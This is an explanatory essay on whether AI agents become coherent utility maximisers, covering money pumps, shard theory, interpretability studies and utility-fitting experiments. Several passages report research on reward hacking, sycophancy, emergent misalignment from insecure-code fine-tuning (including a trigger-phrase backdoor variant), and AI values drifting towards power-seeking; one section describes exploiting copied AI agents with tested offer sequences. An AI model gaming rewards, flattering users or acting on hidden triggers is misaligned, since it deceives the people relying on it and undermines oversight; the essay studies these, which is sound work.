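His examples don't show that the trade-off is unavoidable. In one, a car buyer normally chooses the cheapest car but ignores price differences under $1,000, so that they can choose a much safer one. This buyer has the same circular preferences as the purchasing software, and they could be repaired the same way, by putting a fixed dollar value on each safety star. But someone would have to work out that value, and one for every other feature that matters, which may take more effort than the decision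 is worth.

### Partial coherence

Some philosophers and statisticians reply that limited agents should still be as coherent as they can, because even partial improvements help. Thorstad summarises their main results. Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel have shown that, for a range of accuracy measures, moving incoherent credences straight towards the nearest coherent ones makes them more accurate whatever turns out to be true.

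Suppose a forecaster has a credence of 0.8 in rain and 0.4 in no rain. These should add up to 1, and the nearest pair that does is 0.7 and 0.3. One standard measure of inaccuracy adds up the squared distances from the truth, which counts as 1 for whatever happens and 0 for the alternative:

| Credences (rain, no rain) | Inaccuracy if it rains | Inaccuracy if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.4 | 0.200 | 1.000 |
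| 0.75, 0.35 | 0.185 | 0.985 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 0.180 | 0.980 |

Moving halfway to coherence helps in both cases, and moving all the way helps more. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane have developed a similar argument about betting losses. If the forecaster pays 80p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains and 40p for one worth £1 if it doesn't, they pay £1.20 for a certain £1 and lose 20p. With the halfway credences, they would lose 10p.

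Thorstad accepts these results but says they compare only finished sets of beliefs, not how the agent reached them. To become more coherent, an agent has to change how it thinks, which may lead it to quite different and less accurate beliefs. For example, the forecaster could ensure that the credences always add up by saying 50% every day.

Both sides can be right, because an agent can often reason first and correct any incoherence afterwards. A program could forecast by whatever method works best and then adjust its probabilities to add up to 1. Thorstad doesn't object to giving coherence some weight at this later stage. When the correction takes little effort, De Bona and Staffel's results are a good reason to make it.

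Preferences are harder to make coherent than credences. A credence that it will rain can be more or less accurate because there is a fact about whether it rains, but there may be no such fact about whether an agent should prefer A to B. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, it can remove the cycle by reversing any one of these preferences, and coherence doesn't determine which.

### Which costs carry over to AI agents

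People in the arbitrage experiments stopped losing money because they noticed the losses and remembered them. An AI agent with no memory of earlier sessions would start each one like a person in the first round. But a developer who notices the losses can correct every copy of the agent at once, whereas each person has to learn separately.

Copying an agent can also make it profitable to exploit. Suppose it costs £1,000 to find a sequence of offers that makes an agent lose 2p. Nobody would bother to find one for a person who makes 100 such trades a year, because it would bring in only £2 a year. Using the sequence once on each of a million copies of the same agent would bring in £20,000.

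A sequence of offers that exploits an AI agent may also be easier to find. To exploit a household in the supermarket study, a trader would have had to wait for the right pair of months. Someone with their own copy of an AI agent could test millions of offers on it before approaching anyone else's copy. Bales notes that access to an agent's source code might make some kinds of exploitation more likely. But the developer has the same access and can look for the sequence first.

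Bales points out that fraudsters usually rely on false information, and investors profit from knowing more than the people they trade with. Both methods work even against a perfectly coherent agent, so a developer with limited resources might protect an agent better by improving its knowledge of markets than by removing its last few inconsistencies.

Computers can do only some of these calculations quickly. At a million comparisons per second, a computer could check the 4,498,500 pairs of beliefs in under five seconds. Faster hardware helps much less with NP-hard problems. If a machine chooses what to load in its van by trying every combination of parcels, making it 1,000 times faster lets it handle only about ten more parcels in the same time.

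The link between consistency and wealth is the finding least likely to carry over to AI agents. A person who chooses consistently in an unfamiliar experiment may be good at making decisions in general. But a developer could train an AI agent on budget problems like those in the Dutch study until it scored 1, and the agent might be no better at anything else.

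## Would training or self-modification make a rule-based agent coherent?

An inconsistency between two rules will persist until something changes the rules, however much the agent loses by it. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, names three ways this could happen: the agent could reform itself, its makers or a selection process could correct it, or more coherent agents could outcompete it.

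Grace gives the example of an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and finally saves $1 by agreeing to use the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for less than the original $5 bought. An observer could say that the program wanted this sequence of purchases, since any behaviour fits some utility function. Grace replies that coherence depends on what is going on inside the agent as well as on what it does. She compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy there, while the other can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea, so only the second couple has a conflict to resolve. Similarly, if the program wants both a better membership and more money, but weighs them differently in each comparison, it has a reason to change.

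She also expects the change to make the agent better at getting what it already wanted. For example, an agent that will trade a red ball for anything from 10 to 15 blue ones is more likely to settle on a fixed rate of 12, which wastes less, than to start preferring some odd sequence of trades.

An agent without preferences has no reason of its own to become coherent, but its makers can still have a reason to make it coherent. Suppose you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball, and your AI then buys one for $15 because it values red balls more on Tuesdays. The AI is consistent by its own standards, but together you have spent $2 more than you needed to.

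Self-reform is more demanding. AI Impacts lists four conditions for it: the agent can detect the inconsistency, the likely loss is big enough to matter to it, this motivates it to become coherent, and it can alter its own preferences. A rule-based agent could meet them only if it had a rule for the purpose, such as "if money has gone and nothing else has changed, revise the rule that led to the spending".

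### What a single reward does to conflicting rules

Reinforcement learning, one of the pressures in Yudkowsky's Arbital article, can remove waste that the agent never notices. Suppose the warehouse robot goes to the charger when its battery is below 20% and fetches parcels when it is above 20%. At 19% it drives to the charger, charges to 21%, sets off for a parcel, drops to 19% on the way and turns back. Each rule is sensible on its own, but the robot never delivers a parcel. A reward for each delivery penalises this combination of rules, even if the designer never works out which rule to change.

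A simple model shows how strong this correction is. Suppose two rules conflict in a fraction f of training episodes, and the wasteful response costs d parcels. The robot chooses the better response with probability p, which depends on an adjustable number θ through p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Training changes θ in proportion to its effect on the expected reward, which is

f × d × p(1 − p)

If one conflict occurs in a tenth of episodes and loses the robot two parcels each time, the correction at p = 0.5 is 0.1 × 2 × 0.25 = 0.05. If another occurs in one episode in 10,000 and loses it five parcels, the correction is 0.000125, 400 times weaker. A trader's trick that never comes up in training has f = 0 and gets no correction. The correction is also weak when p is close to zero, because a robot that almost never tries the better response has little chance to learn from it.

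Real neural networks don't have a separate adjustable number for each situation, so a correction learned in one can carry over to others. But it may not carry over far. In 2019, Wei Dai, a writer on AI safety, listed three ways in which Yudkowsky's claim could fail:

- The agent meets situations unlike any it was optimised for. Sufficiently broad training might still produce an explicit maximiser that stays coherent everywhere, but its goals in new situations could be very hard to predict.
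- Developers optimise the agent to use little computing power, so tolerating some incoherence is cheaper than removing it. As computing gets cheaper, a competitor could gain by removing more.
- The developers want the incoherence. Peter Eckersley, for example, suggested handling moral uncertainty by letting a randomly chosen moral theory make each decision. Dai's worry was that one theory might use its turn to rewrite the whole system in its own favour.

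Yudkowsky allows for failures like these. He says an agent could keep a particular incoherence if the optimisation that made the agent highly advanced was sure to overlook it, and the agent's own attempts to improve itself overlooked it too.

Training on one reward also doesn't guarantee that the agent ends up with one goal. The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a robot is rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin, the computation that led to the reward may be "if rubbish is in view, grab it". Training strengthens that computation without necessarily creating a desire for reward. Turner added that selecting for high reward also selects for anything that always accompanies it. If the goal in every training maze is the only red object, training favours agents that seek red objects just as much as agents that seek the goal.

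On this account, a single reward can produce many context-triggered rules, which fit together only where a bad fit has reduced reward. The account's scope is disputed. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports an objection from the pseudonymous writer Gwern that many reinforcement learning algorithms do make reward the agent's target. Turner's argument was about methods that adjust behaviour directly rather than using a model of the world to plan ahead. He now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models have already learned about reward before reinforcement learning begins.

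High reward doesn't show whether an AI is coherent. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that an AI could earn high reward by pursuing reward for its own sake, by following a combination of context-dependent patterns, or by pursuing an almost arbitrary long-term goal. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* applies this to reward hacking, in which an AI gets a high score without doing the task as intended. The AI might do this because it has a coherent desire for reward or because it has "a kludge" of several motives, and only in the first case would an observer expect it to have the same aim in every context.

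### Would the pressure remove every inconsistency?

Bales expects this pressure to make AI systems less exploitable but not immune. Immunity would give limited protection anyway, since a determined opponent could use threats or economic power instead.

The company boards he mentions, which vote by majority, suggest that competition tolerates some inconsistency. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol sit on such a board and rank three plans:

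| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | X | Y | Z |
| Bob | Y | Z | X |
| Carol | Z | X | Y |

The board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Bales adds that democracies survive competition with other states even though successive governments may prefer X to Y, then Y to Z, then Z to X.

The comparison is weaker for AI agents that trade with the public, because anyone can send offers to an AI purchasing agent, while a company's rivals usually can't choose which motions its board votes on or in what order. Boards also meet rarely, and their members can remember earlier votes.

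Bales also tentatively suggests that more intelligence could make coherence harder. An agent that draws finer distinctions has more preferences that can conflict. Three options contain only one set of three that could form a preference cycle, but 100 options contain 161,700. Training might therefore remove old inconsistencies while new abilities create others.

### Does more training unify behaviour?

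The most direct test would follow one model through reinforcement learning and check whether its behaviour in different contexts increasingly serves the same aim. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) comes close, comparing early and late training stages of models related to OpenAI's o3. Both versions showed signs of seeking reward, but the tests showed no clear increase, and the early version scored higher on one group of tests. The paper argues that reward-seeking probably did grow, and that the later model's greater tendency to reason about how it would be assessed distorted the results. If so, longer training makes a unifying motive harder to measure as that motive becomes more important.

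Other evidence concerns the size of the model and the length of its task. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split models' errors into bias and variance, measured here over repeated attempts at the same task. Their measure of incoherence is

variance / (bias² + variance)

A small model with a squared bias of 9 and a variance of 3 scores 25%. A larger model with a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 1 scores 50%, even though its total error is much smaller.

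In tests on models from 2025, this share rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions but not on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned what to aim for sooner than how to pursue it steadily.

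This is a reason not to expect size alone to produce steady pursuit of a goal. But the variance it measures is different from the coherence in the theorems. Software that repeated the same circular series of trades every time would have no variance, despite its circular preferences.

Time to think can make choices fit together better. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, reasoned that a model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They wrote 100 statements in seven versions each, from least to most attractive, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. They then counted how often a model's preference for the statement never fell as the statement improved:

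| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped at every model size, though the largest model did worse than the middle one with or without it. But reasoning about one choice doesn't change the model, so the same inconsistencies remain for the next choice unless developers train the model on the results.

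Reasoning before choosing doesn't always make a model more coherent either, even if it makes the model more decisive. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested four small models and found that their choices were generally less random when they explained their reasoning first. But their bias towards options in a particular position grew in three of the models and switched direction in the fourth.

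Developers can also train for consistency directly. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) describe methods that teach a model to respond the same way when only an irrelevant detail of the prompt changes, and others that give it a stable character. They expect such training to make models more coherent, although they acknowledge that personas still drift in long sessions. More general alignment training has had mixed effects. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) compared the values models expressed when giving five, ten or 20 arguments. Alignment training made these values agree better on one set of questions, but not reliably on another.

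Consistency training also affects which behaviours become more common. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) found that it reliably reduced reward hacking but increased sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The paper suggests this is because reward hacks vary from case to case, whereas agreeing with the user works in almost every case. If that is right, making an agent's rules more consistent could favour the rules that already apply most widely, whether or not they are good.

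### Choosing a coherent successor

Early arguments for coherence relied on an agent rewriting itself. Bales isn't sure that AI systems would do so, but he considers a similar case in which an AI trains its successor. Suppose the purchasing software prefers machine A to B, B to C, and C to A. A coherent successor must lack at least one of these preferences. If it prefers A to C, it will pay to get A instead of C, even though the old software prefers C. This gives the old software a reason not to train such a successor, but only if its preferences are about which machine the factory ends up with, whoever does the buying.

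Three successors would each reverse just one of the software's preferences. Their rankings, from best to worst, are A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B. Suppose the software judges each successor by the machine that successor would buy if all three machines were for sale. The first would buy A, the second B and the third C. The software therefore prefers the first successor to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. These preferences are circular, like its preferences over machines, so they don't determine which successor it should build.

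The software might instead compare costs. It will pay up to 7 to get C in place of A, so a successor that always took A would cost it about 7 each time that choice arose, or about 35 a year if the choice arose five times a year. Each lap of the original money pump costs 3, so switching to this successor pays only if the software expects at least 12 laps a year. With fewer laps, it would do better to stay incoherent or to add a cheap rule that blocks the trades. Grace likewise leaves open whether an incoherent agent should want to reform by its own standards.

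### Values that become simpler

Reflection might give the agent a reason to choose one repair over another, which the cycle itself does not. In *Value systematization*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes how an agent comes to see its existing values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. His clearest example is utilitarianism, which replaces many separate moral intuitions with a concern for total welfare. The agent has to balance simplicity against keeping its existing values and goals, which Ngo calls conservatism.

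Suppose the purchasing software looks for the simplest standard that uses both cost and quality, which is the fixed price per point of quality already suggested as a repair. If the price is above 4.5, the ranking is A–B–C, which keeps two of the three original preferences. If it is below 4.5, the ranking is C–B–A, which keeps only one. No fixed price gives B–C–A or C–A–B. Simplicity therefore eliminates those two of the three successors, and conservatism favours the third, A–B–C, over C–B–A.

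The software still has to give up its preference for C over A, and the two criteria don't determine the exact price per point of quality. Suppose a new machine costs 60 and has a quality of 10. At 5 per point, it is worth −10 and A is worth 7, so the software keeps buying A. At 50 per point, the new machine is worth 440 and A is worth 412, so it buys the new machine. Both prices fit the preferences it kept, but they lead to different choices. This is part of why Ngo worries about systematisation in AI. A system that values curiosity and access to tools might systematise them into a desire for power, and people might not find out until it faced circumstances its training never covered.

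One commenter asked why an agent that values X, Y and Z would rewrite itself to value a simpler W, when it could use W as a shortcut and keep checking that W still served X, Y and Z. Ngo answered that the original values are often too vague to preserve in this way. For example, a rule against lying doesn't settle what counts as a lie or what to do when honesty conflicts with kindness, so the agent has to change the rule to make it usable in such cases.

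That is a good answer for an agent that often meets cases its rules don't settle, but the agent could also add an exception for each case and keep its other rules unchanged. Another commenter compared this to chess experts, whose rules become more detailed and full of exceptions as they improve. Ngo also describes an opposite process, concretisation, in which training narrows a broad value. For example, an AI that wants resources may end up wanting only money if money is the only resource in its training environment.

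Ngo accepts that value systematisation is very speculative. He notes that people rarely systematise their taste in food, and he thinks AI systems may systematise their values much less than people do. If they do, some rules could lose nearly all their influence. For example, someone who values honesty for its own sake might become a utilitarian and start lying whenever it is useful.

### How strong is the pressure?

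Both sides can accept the limited claim that training and reflection tend to remove inconsistencies that come up often, are easy to fix, and lead to losses that the agent or its makers care about. This is close to the weaker claim that Bales accepts, and Grace says that nobody knows how strong the pressure towards coherence is. Yudkowsky advises developers not to let a system's safety depend on an advanced agent becoming coherent.

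Researchers could estimate the strength of the pressure by training many copies of the warehouse robot while varying how often two rules conflict and how many fewer parcels the robot handles because of each conflict. In the simple model above, doubling either figure should double the initial rate of correction. The researchers could then create the same conflict in a building the robots had never seen. If the waste disappeared in the training building but not in the new one, training would have fixed particular situations without making the robots coherent in general.

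The measurements would have to separate lasting inconsistency from noise. *Latent Coherence* (2026) does this for models' probability judgements. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance of rain, an 80% chance that a train will be late if it rains, and a 20% chance if it doesn't. These estimates imply a 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50% chance that the train will be late. If the model's direct estimate is 70%, the gap is 20 percentage points. Repeating the questions in different words shows whether the gap persists. For one model, GLM, the gaps mostly scattered around zero, so averaging several answers would remove much of the inconsistency. Gaps that survive rewording are better evidence that training has left a real conflict. Larger gaps also tended to accompany less accurate answers, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.62, so a developer who wants accuracy has some reason to reduce them.

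*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure objectively how far a system pursues goals. Counting undelivered parcels avoids this problem because nobody has to decide what goals the robot has. But undelivered parcels are failures by the warehouse's standard, so the count would measure how strongly training pushes the robot to serve the warehouse consistently, not whether the robot has developed coherent preferences of its own.

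## Do trained networks act from context-triggered rules?

A programmer wrote the warehouse robot's three rules, so anyone can read them. A trained neural network contains only adjustable numbers called weights, often billions of them, so researchers have to run experiments to find out whether it acts from rules. Shard theory predicts that trained networks do, in a particular sense. Researchers who have looked inside trained networks have found both rules and planning.

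### Shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory in 2022 to explain where human values come from. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by CHAI, Turner's research centre at the time, gives the example of a person whose brain's reward centre responds when they see a friend smile. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. This forms a shard, a computation that influences the person's decisions in situations like those in which it was reinforced.

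Shard theorists expect reinforcement learning to shape AI systems in the same way, and they don't expect the shards to agree. For example, a baby with one shard that grew out of drinking juice and another that grew out of playing with adults might keep switching between the juice and the adults as it notices each.

A shard resembles a context-triggered rule, but it doesn't dictate a response. Shard theorists describe the arbitration between shards as bidding. The agent has a planner, which proposes courses of action, and a model of the world, which predicts their results. Each active shard makes the planner more likely to pick some plans and less likely to pick others, depending on what past reinforcement has favoured.

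Suppose the warehouse robot's battery is at 40% and a parcel is waiting in a distant aisle. The rule "if the battery is below 20%, drive to the charger" has no effect, because the battery is above 20%. But a shard formed around keeping the battery charged could still make the robot less likely to go, if the robot's model predicted that the battery would run out on the way back.

Shards can also affect which other shards become active. Someone with a strong health shard may take a route that avoids the sweet shop, so the craving for sweets never starts. Shard theorists expect shards that work through foresight to gain influence, because they keep being reinforced while others go unused. In a simple model, each shard has a strength s, and the agent follows it with a probability proportional to eˢ. If two shards both have strength 0, the agent follows each half the time. If reinforcement raises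 one of them to 3, the agent follows the other only 1/(1 + e³), or about 5%, of the time. So even if shard theory is right, an agent that starts with many competing influences may not keep them.

### When shards add up to one utility function

Shard theory doesn't specify how bids combine or how much each one counts. The simplest assumption is that each shard gives every plan a score, and the planner picks the plan with the highest weighted total:

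S(x, c) = Σ wᵢ(c) × sᵢ(x)

Here sᵢ(x) is the score that shard i gives to plan x, and wᵢ(c) is the weight of that shard in context c. If the weights are the same in every context, S is a utility function over plans, and the agent's choices can't form a cycle, however many shards it has. If the weights vary with context, the agent has context-dependent utilities and may waste resources.

Turner's example is an agent that cares about dogs and diamonds. Suppose an hour with dogs counts for 5 when the agent is at the park and 2 when it is at work, while a diamond counts for 1 in both places. At the park, the agent will trade four diamonds for an hour with dogs. At work, it will trade an hour with dogs for three diamonds. After both trades, it has as many hours with dogs as before and one diamond fewer. If an hour with dogs counted for 3.5 everywhere, the agent would refuse both trades.

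This example helps to explain two objections to shard theory. The first is that anyone can divide any policy into context-triggered rules. Even a perfect chess player's policy divides into rules such as "in this position, move the rook", so finding such rules in an agent's behaviour doesn't favour shard theory over its rivals. Its proponents have to make the stronger claim that the rules serve different ends, such as juice in one context and company in another. The second objection is that the theory needs a way to identify a shard inside a network, and its proponents have not agreed on a precise definition.

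The other objection is that varied influences can together produce coherent behaviour, as they do when the weights in the formula stay fixed. One of these influences might be a habit of checking for waste, which training would plausibly reinforce. To show that trained agents won't be maximisers, shard theorists therefore have to directly answer the arguments for maximising, whose soundness doesn't depend on whether agents are made of shards.

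### What the theorems ask of an agent with shards

Turner argues that coherence theorems prove less than people infer from them. In a comment quoted in *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, he calls utility "a measuring stick which is pragmatically useful in certain situations". It helps an agent avoid throwing away resources that could have brought it more dogs or more diamonds. But using it for some trades doesn't give the agent a single utility function that it applies in every context. The essay similarly holds that avoiding dominated strategies affects how an agent turns its values into decisions without replacing those values with one fixed ranking.

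The dogs and diamonds example partly supports this. As with the hospital's two spending limits, the agent's two rates might never lead to a loss if it couldn't take diamonds from the park to work, or make up for hours lost in one place with hours in the other. But a capable agent can usually move money, time or computing power between contexts, so this exemption may be small.

Shard theorists also accept that many agents made of shards would become utility maximisers if they had enough time and could modify themselves. They consider this a mild conclusion because the agent would use its existing values to choose the utility function. It would reject a function if it could foresee results that conflicted with those values, such as a universe filled with diamonds and crude imitations of dogs. Critics reply that the agent could choose badly, since its shards may not be clever enough to foresee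 the results, and that competition might push it to become a maximiser before it was ready.

The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much of the original, context-dependent set of values would survive.

### Two goals in a maze

Turner later supervised a study of a network that seemed to have more than one goal (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*). Other researchers had trained the network, which had 3.5 million weights, to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always within the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

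Mini and colleagues looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged. Always predicting that the network would go to the cheese would have been right in 71.4% of them. A statistical model using three distances, including that between the cheese and the corner, was right in 82.4%. The model made over a third fewer errors, so the network's choice depended considerably, though far from completely, on the situation.

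A network that ignores distant cheese could be following a context-triggered rule, or it could be a maximiser that prefers to get its cheese sooner. Only walking distance would affect such a maximiser's choice, but the straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the network's choice even after the researchers had allowed for walking distance. Suppose one piece of cheese is three squares away behind a wall and takes 20 steps to reach, while another is eight squares away and takes ten steps. A network that goes for the first but not the second is responding to how close the cheese looks. A preference for getting cheese quickly wouldn't explain that choice, but a rule triggered by the sight of nearby cheese would.

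The researchers also looked for the parts of the network that produce this behaviour. About halfway through the network, they found 11 channels out of 128 that tracked the location of the cheese. They replaced the activity in these channels with activity recorded in another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, this changed the network's most likely move at the point where the routes diverged in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The researchers could also often send the network to a location they chose by raising one value out of 32,768, though this did not work for every location.

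In another test, the researchers weakened the network's tendency to go to the cheese and strengthened its tendency to go to the corner at the same time, and neither change cancelled the other. This suggests that the two tendencies rely on partly separate mechanisms, as shard theory predicts.

However, the cheese and the corner were always close together in training, so the network never had to learn which mattered more. The experiment shows that training can leave two goals unreconciled when they don't conflict, but not that they would stay unreconciled if training brought them into conflict. The network is also tiny by current standards.

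### Arithmetic from a bag of heuristics

The clearest example of a rule repertoire inside a language model comes from arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four models, the largest with 70 billion weights, answer questions such as "226 − 68 =" in a single step. To find the parts responsible, they replaced the activity in one part of a model with that part's activity on a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and checked whether the answer changed. In Llama3-8B, the model they examined most closely, the parts they identified accounted for 96% of its arithmetic performance.

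In the layers that produce the answer, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, performed most of the computation. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these neurons to simple patterns. For example, one neuron responds to subtractions whose answer is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to a feature of a single number, such as whether the first number is even.

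A simplified example shows how rules like these can produce an exact answer. Suppose that 226 − 68 triggers three rules, and each adds one point to every answer that fits it:

| Rule | Answers that gain a point |
|---|---|
| The answer is between 150 and 180 | 150, 151, 152 … 180 |
| The answer is between 140 and 160 | 140, 141, 142 … 160 |
| The answer ends in 8 | … 148, 158, 168 … |

The number 158 gets three points and no other number gets more than two, so the rules together give the right answer even though none of them can subtract.

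To test whether the model depends on such rules, the researchers disabled all the neurons of one type at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on sums that the rule applied to, and by less on other sums. It didn't fall to zero, partly because each sum triggers several kinds of rule. Disabling neurons from several of the rules relevant to a particular sum did much more damage than disabling the same number from irrelevant rules.

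They also examined copies of the model Pythia-6.9B that its developers had published from different stages of training. The rules already accounted for most of the model's arithmetic in the earliest copy that could do arithmetic well. They found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier method, or that a general algorithm was replacing the rules.

This is strong evidence that context-triggered rules can take the place of a general procedure. It also shows why finding rules inside a network isn't enough to tell whether its behaviour is coherent. The model's correct answers to sums are as consistent with one another as a calculator's. Its errors usually come from the strength of the rules and how they combine, which a list of the rules alone would not reveal, rather than from a missing rule. Sums that the model got wrong triggered more rule neurons on average than those it got right, but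 these neurons added slightly less in total to the score of the correct answer.

The result may not hold for every network. Nikankin and colleagues searched for patterns that people can recognise, and the models they studied treat a number such as 226 as a single unit. A model that reads one digit at a time might learn a method closer to the one taught in schools. Small networks trained only on clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2, have learned a genuine algorithm. A model that writes out its working may also follow a general procedure across the written steps, even if it relies on heuristics for each one.

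### Networks that look ahead

Games are a good place to look for planning, because a network could play either by reacting to patterns or by working out what will happen next, and there is evidence of both. Nikankin and colleagues cite a finding that a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello uses many separate heuristics. But predicting legal moves, unlike winning, takes no foresight.

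*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) tested the network from the chess program Leela Chess Zero without the search through possible moves that the program normally runs alongside it. In positions with a single best line of play, the researchers could read the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy. The network also used this information to choose its current move, since interfering with the activity at the square where the later move would land was unusually likely to disrupt that choice.

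*Planning in a Recurrent Neural Network that Plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque et al., 2024) reports a similar result in a game about pushing boxes onto targets. The network learned from rewards alone and had no built-in search. It solved more puzzles when given extra steps of computation before moving, and it had learned to get those steps in difficult positions by moving in circles. The researchers could also predict its later moves from its internal state, and change those moves by editing that state.

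An outside observer could mistake the pacing for incoherence. It resembles the behaviour of the AI in Yudkowsky's example, which pays for taxi rides that end where they began, but the network was gaining time to plan. To distinguish this from wasted movement, an observer would need to examine the network's internals, or give it more computing time and see whether the pacing stopped.

These experiments are evidence against the idea that training produces only reflexes, but not against shard theory, which already includes a planner. They also don't show that an agent trained on many tasks would have a single utility function. The goal in chess and Sokoban is always the same, so the experiments couldn't test whether a network would pursue different goals in different contexts.

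### How far a trained disposition spreads

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow task can change its behaviour in unrelated situations, which wouldn't happen if training added a separate rule for each situation. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security flaws and didn't mention them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none.

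Two variations of the experiment help explain what the model had learned. In one, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a computer security class. The harmful answers to other questions then largely disappeared, so the insecure code alone had not caused them. In the other, the assistant in the training examples wrote insecure code only when the request contained a particular phrase. The model then gave harmful answers mainly when that phrase was present, even when the question had nothing to do with code. A disposition can therefore affect answers on many topics and still depend on a single trigger.

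Later work suggests that a broad disposition may be easier to learn than a narrow one. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues (2026) trained a model to give bad medical advice while behaving normally otherwise, by penalising changes to its behaviour on other subjects. Without the penalty, training favoured a general tendency to behave badly, which fitted the examples more efficiently.

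In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI linked the effect to patterns of internal activity that resemble a character, including one they called a "toxic persona". Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour. On this account, a little training can strengthen or weaken a character the model had already learned, and so change its behaviour in many contexts at once.

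Good behaviour doesn't always spread beyond the cases a model is trained on. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026) tested this on older versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model. When they trained a model directly on cases resembling a test based on fictional dilemmas, it did better on the test but no better in separate audits. Training a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas reduced its own misconduct on the test almost to zero, even though advising someone is quite different from acting. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did stories about AIs that behave well.

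Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), is more pessimistic about alignment training in general. He reports that it "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

These findings suggest that the breadth of a disposition depends on which shared features the model learns from its training examples, which developers can't easily predict. A model might learn the bad character shared by examples of undisclosed security flaws, but only the test features shared by examples that closely resemble a test.

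A disposition can be broad without being coherent. The model trained on insecure code behaved badly across many subjects, but it did so inconsistently, and most of its answers to the selected questions were not harmful. When training changes behaviour in only one setting, it can create conflicts that waste resources. Suppose developers train a shopping agent to be careful with its owner's money, but the habit doesn't carry over to booking travel. The agent might take up an hour of its owner's time to save £5 on groceries, then spend an extra £50 on a train that arrives an hour earlier. Its owner has lost £45 and saved no time. Finding the two habits inside the network would not be enough to reveal this loss, because it depends on the rates at which the agent trades time for money, and finding those rates requires comparing its choices in both settings.

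## Do language models choose as if they had one utility function?

In simple multiple-choice tests, language models largely choose as if they had one utility function. A single ranking of outcomes, fitted to some of a model's choices, can predict over 90% of its other choices. But the ranking often changes when researchers reverse the order of the options, and models don't write any better for a reward they rank highly than for one they rank low. Context-triggered rules could explain these departures, but so could random noise, and the experiments so far don't clearly separate the two.

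### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They asked 23 language models which of two outcomes the model would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They asked each question with the outcomes in both orders, usually ten times.

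A model's answers can vary from one attempt to the next, so the researchers treated the utility of each outcome x as a random quantity, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The model then picks x over y with probability

Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. Suppose a pet parrot has a mean utility of 1.0 and a kayak 0.4, each with a variance of 0.5. The means differ by 0.6 and the square root is 1, so the model should pick the parrot Φ(0.6), or about 73%, of the time.

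The researchers fitted the means and variances to some of a model's choices and then predicted the rest. This step answers part of the triviality objection, because a utility function written to match past choices could easily fail on new ones. The predictions became more accurate as models became more capable, and so did other signs of coherence:

- Consistency: more capable models picked the same outcome more reliably when they saw the same pair again in either order.
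- Cycles: in the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three outcomes formed a preference cycle. Coin flips would produce a cycle 25% of the time.
- Gambles: the utility of a gamble came closer to the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. This held even when the model had to supply the probabilities itself, as with the result of a future election.
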